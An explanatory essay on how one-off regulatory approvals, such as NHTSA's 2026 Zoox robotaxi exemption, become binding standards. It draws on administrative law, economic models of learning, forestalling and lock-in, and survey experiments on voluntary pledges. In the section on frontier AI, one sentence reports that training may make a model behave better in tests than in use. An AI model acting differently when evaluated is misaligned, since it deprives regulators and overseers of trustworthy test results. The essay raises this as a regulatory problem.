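# Whether early one-off safety approvals become binding standards for AI

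## One-off approvals and the ways they can turn into rules

A one-off approval is a permission, with or without conditions, that a regulator gives to one applicant because no general rule fits its product. Aviation authorities, medical device regulators and road safety agencies all give such permissions, and governments now face similar choices about artificial intelligence (AI). For example, Zoox, which is owned by Amazon, builds a robotaxi with no steering wheel or brake pedal because no human will ever drive it. US safety standards require a brake pedal, but on 30 July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes those standards, accepted the car on conditions. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

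Zoox had applied eleven months earlier, on 22 August 2025. Congress lets NHTSA exempt a vehicle temporarily on any of four grounds, if the exemption also serves the public interest and the aims of the safety statute. Zoox applied on the ground that obeying the rules would stop it from selling a car at least as safe overall as one that complied, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026). It asked for relief from parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, lamps, brakes and crash protection. In its *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption*, NHTSA accepted the safety argument and attached terms that it can revise as the technology matures. The main terms, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, are that trained remote assistants must be available at all times,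 the cars may not run in adverse weather, Zoox must report monthly on events such as lane departures, and NHTSA can order the whole fleet to stop.

None of this binds Waymo, Tesla or any other maker. That could change through hardening, the process by which the terms of a one-off approval, trial or pledge come to bind firms that were not party to it.

Regulators have several names for such permissions. An exemption or a waiver lets a firm depart from an existing rule, usually on stated conditions. In *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, tried to distinguish the two, using "waiver" for powers that Congress gives expressly and "exemption" for powers it gives by implication. NHTSA doesn't follow this distinction, since it grants "exemptions" under a power Congress gave it expressly.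 Aviation authorities write special conditions, which are safety requirements for one aircraft design whose novel feature the rules do not cover. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a few firms operate under relaxed or adapted rules for a limited time.

Before any regulator acts, companies can also make voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires. For example, some AI developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities they test for and which safeguards those capabilities trigger. These commitments involve no approval, but a legislature can later copy them into law, so they too can become binding standards.

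### Why regulators decide case by case

US administrative law gives agencies two ways to make policy. In rulemaking, an agency writes a general rule for the future, normally after publishing a draft and taking comments. In adjudication, it decides a matter that concerns particular parties and issues an order. *Chenery II Revisited* (Deacon, 2024) notes that adjudication includes licensing, so granting permission to one named firm is adjudication.

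Agencies get much of their freedom to choose between writing general rules and deciding case by case from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1947. The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise the company. Under one plan, the purchases would have given them more than 10% of the new common stock. No rule forbade the purchases and there was no fraud, but the SEC refused to let the managers convert the shares. The managers' side argued that, without an existing rule, the SEC could only write one for future cases and had to approve this transaction. The Court disagreed, holding that the SEC had to grant or refuse the application before it, whether or not it had written a general rule on the point.

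Justice Murphy gave three reasons why an agency needs this freedom. The agency may face a problem it could not reasonably have foreseen, it may have too little experience with a problem to justify "rigidifying its tentative judgment into a hard and fast rule", or the problem may vary so much from case to case that no general rule can capture it. He still wrote that agencies should fill the gaps in a statute by rulemaking as much as possible.

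The point about experience is the most relevant one for new technology. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies much the same reasoning to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Specific rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Because the risks are poorly understood and regulators have limited expertise, Schuett and colleagues would start with broad principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers follow them, and move towards specific rules over time. They concede that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong, including the assumption that developers are best placed to innovate on safety practices.

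Case-by-case policymaking has had critics from the start. Justice Jackson, dissenting in *Chenery*, accused the SEC of "administrative authoritarianism". Lawson and Postell (2023) argue that lawyers have overread the decision and that agency lawmaking by adjudication is constitutionally doubtful enough to deserve a strong presumption against it. Much of the recent criticism concerns retroactivity, in which an agency announces a new standard and immediately applies it to people who could not have known of it. That criticism applies less to approvals, because the applicant learns the terms before it goes to market. But firms outside the proceeding may later face terms that the agency settled with somebody else. NHTSA invited comments on the Zoox application and received 120, but rivals have little reason to contest conditions that do not yet apply to them.

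Deacon thinks that rulemaking may well be the better tool in many circumstances, but still defends the *Chenery* rule. An agency must give reasons for its decisions and decide like cases alike, so its reasons for approving one applicant also bear on the next. If this is right, one-off approvals harden into rules to some extent through ordinary administrative law, whether or not any official intends it.

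### How one decision comes to bind other firms

The most visible route is codification, writing the terms of an approval into a statute or regulation. ACUS advises agencies that have granted many similar waivers to consider revising the rule. The usual example is US drone regulation, which moved from individual exemptions to general rules. NHTSA may be doing the same for robotaxis after exempting a single passenger vehicle. It has proposed or announced changes to seven of the eight standards from which it exempted Zoox, all but the one on glazing, and expects that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once it finishes.

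An approval can also serve as a precedent. In *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a requirement that employers supply a list of their employees before a union election. The National Labor Relations Board had adopted the requirement while deciding a dispute that involved other parties. Justice Black and two colleagues found nothing wrong with adopting it this way, but according to Deacon, a majority of the Justices seemed to impose a procedural limit on the practice. Deacon also holds that policies of this kind do not bind the way a regulation does.

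Precedent is firmer in medical device law. The US Food and Drug Administration uses De Novo classification for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no approved forerunner. For a moderate-risk type, the agency sets requirements, called special controls, that every later device of that type must meet. The first device can then serve as a predicate, a marketed device that makers compare a new one to when seeking clearance.

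Technical standards are a slower way for an approval to become a rule. A standard is a formal specification of good practice, often written by an industry body, and it isn't binding by itself. An agency may then incorporate a private standard into regulation, as a 2023 primer from the course provider AI Safety Fundamentals explains. On the day it approved Zoox, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, a trade association, to gather data for the first performance standards for automated vehicles. According to Baker Donelson, NHTSA has said that it places reporting conditions on exempted vehicles to collect the data needed for a national standard. Zoox's experience could therefore shape the requirements for its rivals even if no one copies its exemption.

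Finally, an approval can become binding in practice without any change in law, if refusing to comply would do a firm too much harm. Baker Donelson, a law firm that sells compliance advice, tells other makers to start now on the documentation and reporting systems that Zoox's conditions imply, since regulators will probably ask for them. The firm has a commercial interest in saying so, and its advice does not show that makers have followed it. The terms that US officials negotiated with AI developers over the release of particular models in 2026 raise the same issue.

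### When an approval does not harden

Some approvals end without becoming general rules. In February 2020 NHTSA gave Nuro a temporary exemption for up to 5,000 small driverless delivery vehicles without mirrors or a windscreen over two years. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Nuro had to report on its operations and consult the communities where the vehicles would run. More than six years later, in July 2026, NHTSA was considering a separate request from Robomart for an exemption from the same low-speed vehicle standard, again for a vehicle with no human driver aboard. The reporting duties may have carried over, since Zoox received similar ones, but the similarity alone does not show that NHTSA took them from Nuro's exemption.

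In other cases a rule follows, but its content differs from the approval's. An exemption sets out what a firm need not do and what it must do instead, and a later rule can adopt either part without the other. NHTSA told the magazine Reason, for *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026), that it plans to drop requirements that make sense only for human drivers, and that its new standards will let developers certify their own vehicles. Such a rule would extend Zoox's freedoms to all developers but might not require the remote assistants and monthly reports that Zoox must provide. Baker Donelson expects the closer oversight to carry over into national rules, but the matter was still open at the end of July 2026. A new rule can also include grandfathering, which lets holders of an earlier approval continue under its terms, so that similar products face two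 sets of requirements.

The last possibility is forestalling, in which voluntary action weakens or delays a law. If a pledge or a well-run trial persuades legislators that the problem is under control, the early decision prevents the rule it might have become. This is hard to detect in the records because the law was never passed.

### Five questions for tracing a rule to an approval

A rule that resembles an earlier approval may owe nothing to it. Five questions help to tell the difference.

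1. Did the rule come later?
2. Do its terms match the approval?
3. Does the official record cite the approval?
4. Does the rule bind firms that were not party to the approval?
5. Would the rule have looked the same without the approval?

It can be unclear whether an approval or a proposed rule came first. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to let robotaxis operate without brake pedals, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). That was a month before it granted the Zoox exemption, but ten months after Zoox applied. Zoox had also held a narrower exemption, for demonstration rides, since August 2025. Whether the proposal came first therefore depends on whether one counts from the grant, the application or the demonstration exemption.

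A rule may copy an approval's freedoms without its conditions, or the reverse, so the two need to be checked separately. A citation in the record is some evidence that the rule drew on the approval, but an agency can cite an approval to support a decision it had already made, and it can borrow from one without citing it. A rule's text usually shows whether it applies to other firms. De facto obligations have no text, so the evidence has to come from what the other firms do.

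The last question is the hardest because nobody can observe what would have happened if the regulator had refused. The approval and the rule often have a common cause. NHTSA would have faced pressure to revise standards written for human drivers even if Zoox had never applied, because automated driving was developing anyway. The Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, directed both the exemption and the work on standards under one policy agenda. Regulators also tend to waive rules they already think are obsolete. When NHTSA approved Nuro's vehicle in 2020, Elaine Chao, then Transportation Secretary, said that mirrors and windscreens "no longer make sense" on such vehicles. Similar terms can also arise independently. A House committee's draft bill of May 2026, released two months before the Zoox decision, would require makers of driverless commercial vehicles to show that the vehicles are at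 least as safe as human-driven ones and to report serious crashes. The reporting duty follows an NHTSA order of 2021.

Some evidence can help show whether an approval influenced a later rule. Investigators can compare drafts from before and after the approval, or look at a regulator elsewhere that faced the same product and gave no approval. They can also look for unusual details that appear in both the approval and the rule. For example, Zoox may not carry unaccompanied children under eight, and if a national rule set exactly that age limit, it probably wouldn't be a coincidence. A general duty to report crashes would be much weaker evidence, because any regulator might think of it.

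### Safety knowledge and incumbent advantage

Hardening matters partly because it affects safety knowledge, which is tested information about how a product fails and what prevents it from failing. This information must be available to the regulator and to other firms, so a company's private log of near misses does not count. Supporters of exemptions often promise such knowledge. In *Comments of the R Street Institute in RFC on Zoox Petition*, Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, supported the petition by arguing that exempted vehicles would yield real-world safety data in a controlled manner, and that regulators could use the data to develop new standards.

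One way to measure how much firms and regulators learn from a one-off approval is to look at what data the firm must report, how often, and who may read it. Zoox sends NHTSA monthly reports, crash data and video. Competitors see less, at least of the application, because Zoox sought confidential treatment for parts of it and the public docket holds redacted versions. The other measure is failure rates, such as crashes per mile or recalls per approved product, which should fall over time if firms and regulators are learning. But a firm under special reporting duties may look worse than its rivals only because it has to disclose more.

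Incumbent advantage is a lead over later entrants that a firm holds because of how it was regulated, not because its product is better. In *Unrules*, Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021) warn that wide discretion to grant waivers and exemptions can give businesses undue influence over the law. Reason applies this concern to Zoox, which it calls the first and only automated vehicle company with a commercial exemption, and cites NHTSA's plan for oversight that can "evolve as Zoox’s technology advances". However, Nuro had an exemption in 2020, though for a delivery vehicle that carried no people. NHTSA's phrase also refers only to how it will supervise Zoox and does not commit it to building general standards around the company.

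The time and cost of entering the market directly measure such an advantage. Zoox waited 342 days for NHTSA's answer. If the next maker of a car without controls waits three months because NHTSA learned from reviewing Zoox, then Zoox's rivals benefit from that review without waiting as long. If the next maker waits two years because the agency now treats Zoox's design as the normal one, Zoox has a real advantage.

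Market share is easier to count but harder to interpret. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, dominates the US robotaxi market, and its current fleet does not need the federal permission that Zoox had to seek, according to TTNews' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. So Zoox, which holds the first approval, is among the firms trying to catch up. A gain in its market share would not show much about the approval's effect, since passengers might just prefer its car. It would be more useful to compare Zoox with later makers of passenger cars that have no manual controls, but no other such maker had an exemption when NHTSA granted Zoox's.

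## What formal models predict about learning, first movers and lock-in

Zoox's 342-day wait could make entry easier or harder for the next maker of a car without controls. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of both outcomes. In some, a regulator learns from one applicant after another. In others, firms restrain themselves to prevent a law, or an early choice becomes too hard to abandon. Each model below explains only part of how a one-off approval becomes a general rule.

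### Approval by a regulator that learns

In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) modelled an agency that favoured no firm and found that established firms still fared better. Many economists suspect capture, meaning that the industry has made the agency serve its interests, when an agency treats large, old firms better than small, new ones. George Stigler, who gave capture theory its best-known form, advised scholars to infer a regulation's real purpose from who benefits. Carpenter's model shows that this inference can fail.

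In Carpenter's model, an agency reviewing a new drug knows how many patients it will cure but not how dangerous it is. The harm observed in trials by time t is X(t) = μt + σz(t), where μ is the true danger and σz(t) is random noise. The agency starts with an estimate of μ that has variance s and updates it as data arrive. By time t, the variance has fallen to S(t) = 1/(1/s + t/σ²). Carpenter treats approval as irreversible, because a recall would not repair the agency's reputation. Delay also hurts the agency, since patients and firms press for a decision.

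The agency's best policy is to approve once its estimate of the danger falls below a threshold, η(t) = δA − [S(t)²/2σ²]F″. Here A is the agency's payoff from approving, δ discounts the future, and F″ is the curvature of the value of continuing the review. The term [S(t)²/2σ²]F″ is the agency's gain from waiting for more data. This gain is large early in a review, so the threshold is low and quick approvals are rare. As the gain shrinks, the threshold rises towards δA.

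Carpenter then assumes that part of a drug's danger comes from the firm that makes it. The agency learns about a firm from each application, so a firm that has applied many times starts its next review with less uncertainty and faces an easier threshold. A firm with a worse safety reputation than average can win approval faster than an unknown firm with identical trial data, if its reputation isn't too bad and the approval comes early enough.

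Being first with a treatment also speeds approval. Carpenter assumes that patients stop lobbying once they have a drug that works for them. Suppose every drug for a disease cures 40% of the patients who take it. The first drug satisfies 40% of all patients, the second adds 24% and the third about 14%. The agency therefore gains less from each successive approval and takes longer to grant it, with the biggest difference between the first drug and the second. The first drug can keep its advantage even when later drugs are better, but not when the improvement is very large, for example if the agency expects the first drug to cure 10% of patients and the second 90%.

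*Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Zucker, Carpenter and five co-authors, 2010) tested this on 1,080 new drugs submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1950 and 2006 and later approved. Later entrants waited longer. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of entry order went with 3.6 more months of expected review. Disease characteristics seemed to explain the pattern better than firm characteristics, which fits pressure from patients better than regulatory capture. Because the sample contains only approved drugs, it can't show whether late entrants were also refused more often.

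The 2004 model takes applications as given, although a firm decides whether to apply partly by guessing what the agency will do. Carpenter and Ting let firms choose in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, and found that when testing is short, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from large firms and to reject good ones from small firms. When testing is long, the pattern reverses. The 2004 model also assumes that the agency has a perfect memory. Real officials leave and take what they know with them, and Carpenter suspects that this would help large firms whose reputations are well known outside the agency.

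For one-off approvals, the model's bigger gap is its assumption that the agency learns nothing from one firm's drug that helps it judge another firm's. Supporters of the Zoox exemption promised that kind of learning. If it does happen, later applicants also start with less uncertainty, and the pioneer's effort shortens their wait. Ariel Stern's finding that pioneers of new medical devices waited longer than the firms that followed them is consistent with this. The early-entrant advantage also depends on organised consumers who have no alternative, so it fits a drug for an untreated disease much better than a robotaxi in a city with many taxis.

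### Whether approval suits frontier AI

Twenty years later, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked in *An FDA for AI?* whether the FDA's method would work for frontier AI. They define approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator requires a firm to test before it goes further, and uses the results to decide whether it may. They argue that this works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product, a molecule, and the firm behind it, and can see that trials are taking place. In their account, specialists also know most of the harms to look for and how to measure them, and drug companies find it hard to sell a new medicine in secret because insurers and licensed doctors stand between them and the patient.

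Frontier AI meets these conditions less well. Developers and customers can modify a released model or embed it in other software, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. Nobody can assign a probability to a harm nobody has imagined yet. Tests can mislead, partly because training may make a model behave better in tests than in use. Regulators also see far less of AI developers than of banks, which US government agencies supervise with more than 60,000 examiners.

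The difficulty of defining the product also limits what a regulator can learn from one approval. The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. What a regulator learns about one AI model applies to another only as far as the two are alike, so approving one developer's model may teach it little about the next developer's. Learning also depends on firms carrying out the studies they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

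Carpenter and Ezell conclude only that the conditions for approval of AI may not exist yet, not that approval is impossible. US drug regulation began in 1906 without any power to block a drug before sale. Review before marketing came in the 1930s, and Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962. Reporting duties and other light rules could build up the same kind of knowledge about AI that regulators gained about drugs. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a serious objection to going slowly, that the worst harms may be hard to recover from and may call for strict rules at the start.

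Comparing this argument with the 2004 model raises another problem. In an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) argued that approval is more feasible when there are few producers. But approval tends to favour established firms, so a regulator could end up with the concentrated industry that makes its work easier, without intending to and without being captured.

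### Voluntary action to forestall a law

In 1995 six of Wall Street's largest securities firms agreed to tighten their controls on selling derivatives, hoping to head off legal restrictions. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents the standard model of such behaviour and applies it to pollution.

The game has three stages. Identical firms first choose, irreversibly, how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see these cuts and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law. If they do, firms lobby against them, and the outcome sets a legal requirement on top of the voluntary cut. Finally, the firms compete in the market.

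Consumers stay out of politics if a voluntary cut is worth at least as much to them as a law would be, minus the cost of obtaining the law. Because organising and lobbying are expensive, firms can cut less than the law would require and still keep consumers from lobbying. Maxwell and colleagues show that the size of the voluntary cut depends on how hard it is for consumers to organise. If organising is extremely hard, firms do nothing because they face no threat of a law. As organising gets easier, firms have to cut more. If it becomes very easy, forestalling the law may cost firms more than fighting it, and they may stop making voluntary cuts.

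Firms also have an incentive to free-ride, since each would like the others to make the cuts while it benefits from the absence of a law. If they can't coordinate, firms can still forestall a law, but in a narrower range of cases. This fits the survey experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017), in which voluntary programmes reduced demand for law only when nearly the whole industry joined.

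In this model, forestalling a law through voluntary cuts leaves both firms and consumers better off than a political fight would. Firms act only if it raises their profits, and consumers accept only if lobbying would leave them worse off. Voluntary cuts also improve what consumers would get if they did lobby, because a later law would add to those cuts and the total would be higher than without them. The result holds when lobbying by one side has only a small effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that antitrust authorities should let firms coordinate on voluntary cuts, and that governments should be careful about subsidising consumer lobbying.

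Their evidence comes from US releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 although no regulation limited them. States with more conservation-group members per head had lower releases for each dollar of goods shipped. To allow for environmentalists possibly preferring to live in clean states, they predicted membership from factors such as education and voting. Those factors may affect pollution in other ways, so the correction is imperfect. The data also show at most that the threat of a law made firms cut pollution, not that the cuts prevented a law.

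The model assumes that voluntary action is binding, as when a firm builds a cleaner plant, but an AI company can withdraw a published safety policy. It also assumes that firms are identical, so it can't show whether the firm that pledges first gains anything over its rivals.

Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, add an activist group that can boycott the firm and a regulator that can step in. In their game, self-regulation saves the government administrative costs but causes delay. Without an active regulator, the firm restrains itself to prevent or end a boycott, and activist pressure helps the activists and hurts the firm. When there is an active regulator, the firm restrains itself to prevent regulation, and activist pressure has the opposite effects. A plausible explanation is that the campaign gives the regulator a reason to wait and lets the firm settle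 for less than the law activists could otherwise have expected.

Competition also matters, according to a summary of the model on the LSE USAPP blog (2018). In a competitive industry, customers can easily switch, so activists can organize boycotts with little effort and firms give in quickly. Where customers have few alternatives, boycotts are rare and the regulator usually settles the matter. The model includes only one firm, so it can't show how a deal between that firm and the regulator would affect other companies.

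### Lock-in

A first approval may also matter because later choices build on it. In "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events" (1989), the economist Brian Arthur studied technologies that become more attractive as more people adopt them, because engineers learn to build them better, suppliers appear, and users share know-how.

Arthur gives a numerical example. Technology X is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions. Technology Y is worth 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. The first adopter chooses X, which makes X better for the next one, so later adopters choose X too. If people had chosen Y from the start, it would have been as good as X after 30 adoptions, and after 100 it would have been worth 34, compared with 20 for X. Nobody switches, because the first person to try Y would get only 4.

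In the main model, some adopters prefer technology X and others prefer Y, and they arrive in random order. Each weighs personal taste against the number of people already using each technology. While the numbers are close, everyone follows their own taste. Eventually a chance run of adopters who prefer X puts it so far ahead that everyone after them chooses X, even those who prefer Y. The same could have happened with Y, so chance early events decide which technology wins, and it need not be the better one. This result depends on the gains from adoption continuing to grow. If they stop growing early, both technologies can survive.

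The standard historical case is Robin Cowan's "Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in" (1990). Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons, dominate nuclear power worldwide, although Cowan reports that many specialists thought other designs were better. He attributes this dominance largely to the US Navy, which chose light water for submarines and paid to develop it. When the US government wanted a civilian power station in the 1950s, the navy's type of reactor was the most developed, so the Shippingport plant of 1957 used it. Manufacturers then sold light-water plants on attractive terms and gained experience with each order. By the time gas-cooled and heavy-water designs were ready to compete, light water was entrenched.

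Such accounts of lock-in are hard to verify because nobody can observe the alternative. With the same money, gas-cooled reactors might or might not have improved as much as light-water reactors did. In "Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History" (1995), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that lock-in counts as a mistake only if people at the time could have known of a better option and reached it at reasonable cost. Lock-in was also incomplete, since Canada kept using heavy-water reactors.

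The navy's choice was a purchasing decision, not a safety approval, but safety rules later followed it. In 1971 the US Atomic Energy Commission adopted general design criteria for nuclear plants. The criteria set requirements for water-cooled plants similar to plants that already had construction permits, and were only guidance for other types. This is a fairly pure case of hardening, since the text of the rule refers to the earlier permits. The rule can't have caused light water's success, because light water already led the US market. It could only make that lead harder to overturn, since a company with a different reactor had to work out with the regulator which criteria applied. In 2019 Congress ordered the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to write a framework open to any reactor technology.

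### When the rule copies the first mover

In "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman studied firms that deliberately try to harm competitors, unlike the adopters in Arthur's model. A leading firm can profit from a measure that raises production costs for everyone, including itself, if it hurts rivals more. This works when the price the leader can charge rises by more than its own average cost. The leader doesn't need to drive anyone out of business or sell at a loss, so this strategy is cheaper than a price war.

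A safety rule can keep new firms out of a market even if nobody planned it. Kip Viscusi, whom Carpenter quotes, observed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the US workplace standard on cotton dust once they had complied with it. He presumed that the cost of compliance now kept newcomers out.

The following example uses invented figures. Firm A wants to sell a new kind of product and spends 10 to establish a safety test for it, which the regulator accepts. The regulator then writes a general rule. The rule can state the outcome products must achieve, in which case firm B uses what A's work revealed and complies for 4. The rule can instead copy A's design, in which case B must pay 14 to rebuild its product to match. Each firm earns 9 before these costs if both are in the market, and A earns 20 if it is alone.

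| | Rule states the outcome | Rule copies A's design |
|---|---|---|
| B's profit before compliance | 9 | 9 |
| B's cost of compliance | 4 | 14 |
| B's result if it enters | 5 | −5 |
| B's decision | enters | stays out |
| A's profit before the cost of the test | 9 | 20 |
| A's cost of the test | 10 | 10 |
| A's result | −1 | 10 |

If the rule specifies an outcome, A loses 1 by going first and B makes 5. If the rule requires A's design, A makes 10 and B never enters. A would therefore pay up to 11 to get the design rule. It could argue for that rule sincerely, since its design is the only one with a safety record.

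The outcome rule looks better, but if A expects it, A won't pay for the test, and nobody gets the safety knowledge. A regulator could solve this by making B pay A to use A's data. With a fee of 3, both firms end up with 2. The design rule also has a legitimate use where regulators cannot measure the outcome and can only check whether a product has certain features. This situation could realistically arise with AI models, because they are difficult to test, as Carpenter and Ezell describe.

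The result depends on the figures. If each firm expected 15 instead of 9, B would enter under either rule, with a profit of 11 or 1. A's advantage would then come from B having less money to spend, or from B's higher prices if the extra cost recurs with every unit sold.

### Predictions that records can test

Carpenter offers a way to tell whether an agency is learning or captured. If it is only learning, most of large firms' advantage should disappear once researchers account for how many applications each firm has made before. If it is captured, size should still matter. The invented example also suggests that fewer firms will follow the pioneer when a rule copies its design than when the rule sets an outcome, and that the pioneer will lobby for a rule that copies its design.

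Learning spreads to other firms when their products are similar enough for the same evidence to apply, and either they can see that evidence or the regulator can use it on their behalf. One test is to compare review times for the pioneer's second application and a rival's first. If only the pioneer's reviews get shorter, the agency has mostly learned about the pioneer, but if the rival's do too, it has learned about the technology. Under lock-in, reviews should get shorter only for products that resemble the first one, while unusual designs wait as long as before or longer. Reviews may also get shorter because the agency has become less strict, so it helps to check failure rates too.

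Pledges should be most common where opponents could obtain a law but only with considerable effort and expense, and rarer where opponents are powerless or very strong. Pledges should forestall a law more often when nearly all firms join. Anything that makes it easier for opponents to organise, such as compulsory disclosure, should at first lead to stronger pledges and, if it goes far enough, to a law. Because a forestalled law leaves no record, testing these predictions requires a comparison with a similar industry or country where firms made no pledge.

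## Survey experiments on whether voluntary pledges weaken demand for law

Some researchers study forestalling with survey experiments. They give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of what companies are doing, then ask everyone whether the government should step in. Because the groups are random, any sizeable difference in their answers is due to the descriptions. These experiments test the assumption, made in models of forestalling, that people demand less law when firms act first, but not whether legislators then pass less of it.

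### Voluntary programmes and strict environmental laws

Most later studies respond to the experiments that Malhotra and colleagues ran in the United States between 2013 and 2016. The respondents were 1,708 members of the public, two samples of government officials, and two groups of environmental activists: 2,374 people linked to the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed an online climate petition.

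The surveys covered six issues, each with a strict law the government might adopt. Five of the laws were bans, for example on selling bluefin tuna, and the sixth would have required all new cars to reach 60 miles per gallon by 2020. Respondents first read an argument for and against the law and said whether they supported it. They then read that companies had voluntarily agreed to do something less drastic, and answered again.

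The scenarios varied in breadth, with either all or half of the companies in the industry taking part, and in depth. In the tuna scenario, companies agreed not to fish in 40% of the waters where bluefin live (deep) or in 20% (shallow). In the car scenario, the shallow promise of 40 miles per gallon was close to the existing federal standard. Finally, each respondent read the same scenario with the breadth switched and answered a third time.

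Malhotra and colleagues measured support on a seven-point scale and rescaled it to 0–100, so one step on the original scale is about 17 points. The table shows how far support fell or rose after people read about a programme. Each range covers separate estimates for the first, second and third issue that a respondent saw.

| Group | All firms, deep | All firms, shallow | Half of firms, deep | Half of firms, shallow |
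|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −2 to −3 | −1 to −3 |
| Petition signatories | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 | 0 to +1 |
| Officials, 2015 | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 | −2 to +1 |

A shallow programme reduced demand for law nearly as much as a deep one, as long as every firm joined. Deep measures reduced it by an extra 4 to 8 points among activists and 1 to 4 points among officials. The general public also wanted less law when firms acted, and less still when all of them did, but it did not distinguish between deep and shallow programmes.

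The estimates rarely differ by more than three points between issues. Malhotra and colleagues widened their confidence intervals to account for multiple comparisons. Asking people for their opinion first might have affected their later answers, so in 2018 they repeated the experiment on two issues, with about 2,000 people each, and skipped the first question for some participants. Skipping it made little difference.

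It is less clear how many firms must join for the effect to appear. In the 2017 working paper, it appeared "only when nearly all companies" took part, while according to the published abstract it was strongest when all companies did. The published, weaker claim fits the data better. Audubon affiliates who read the half-industry scenario first lowered their support by 6 points for a deep programme and 3 for a shallow one. Those who had already read about a whole industry taking part did not lower theirs. So part of the gap between broad and narrow programmes comes from the contrast between them, and real voters may never see the two side by side.

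A second survey of 608 officials, in 2016, varied participation in finer steps. Support for the law fell by 1 to 4 points when half the firms took part, 4 to 5 points when 75% did, 7 to 11 when 95% did, and 12 to 16 when all did. Going from 95% to 100% increased the drop by about 5 points on average, more than going from 75% to 95% did. A few firms that refuse to join could therefore deprive an industry of a good part of the benefit, which gives the others a reason to pressure them.

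The officials were mostly local. About one in eleven of those invited in 2015 finished the survey, and one in seventeen in 2016. Federal officials made up 11% of the first sample (roughly 100 people) and 6% of the second (roughly 36). The surveys therefore provide little evidence about the people who would write a national safety law.

### Corporate action can also raise support for law

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, tested whether voluntary changes by companies can instead strengthen demand for law. News of such a change may convince people that the private sector is already handling the problem, but it may also alert them to a problem they think the government should regulate. In two studies, they found that announced changes in corporate practice can increase support for legislation, although the effect depended on people's political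 orientation. They suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements when explaining a bill to the public.

This seems to contradict Malhotra and colleagues' findings, but the two studies measured support for different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about legislation that would require the practice companies had adopted. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went much further than the voluntary programme, such as a ban on genetically modified food when companies had only agreed to label it. One pledge could well have both effects, making a ban look unnecessary but a law that copies the pledge look reasonable and affordable, since firms are already complying.

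That distinction matters for whether pledges become binding law, because a law that codifies a pledge is closer to the laws in Dana and Nadler's studies. If both results hold, a pledge makes it easier to pass a law that copies it and harder to pass a stricter one. To test this directly, researchers would have to ask the same people about both kinds of law.

### When critics call a pledge greenwashing

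Firms that make shallow pledges risk exposure by critics. In *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, Kolcava (2022) used a survey experiment with 2,112 Swiss adults to test whether this exposure restores demand for law. The experiment covered two real cases, disposable plastic in shops and the carbon dioxide emissions of imported cars.

Kolcava reasons that the more people think firms already do, the less they expect a new law to add and the more costly they expect further cuts to be. Both beliefs lower demand for law. An accusation of greenwashing, meaning that a firm exaggerates its environmental efforts, should raise demand by making people think that firms are doing less.

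One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Another read about the industry's voluntary efforts, such as a promise by retailers to cut plastic packaging by an amount equal to almost 5% of Swiss household plastic waste. A third read the text on voluntary efforts, followed by what looked like a magazine article accusing the firms of misleading their customers.

Compared with the neutral text, the accusation substantially lowered the perceived effectiveness of voluntary measures, by 0.68 on a seven-point scale, and made people more likely to think that protecting the environment was against the firms' economic interest. But it barely changed support for law. The largest pooled difference was in support for compulsory reporting, which was 0.16 higher than among people who had read only about the voluntary efforts. This difference, equal to about 3 points on the 0 to 100 scale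 that Malhotra and colleagues used, was only marginally significant. Support for laws that would directly cut plastic use or car emissions did not change significantly.

The effects differed by political leaning, which the averages do not show. People on the left, and those who cared most about the environment, supported law less after reading about voluntary efforts, and the accusation did not raise their support above the neutral group's level. On the right, support rose somewhat after the accusation, and the rise was significant in some comparisons. Kolcava also notes that support for regulating plastic was already high, which left little room for it to rise. People who read the accusation against retailers felt more responsible as consumers, so some may have decided to shop differently instead of asking for a law.

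### Why the studies disagree
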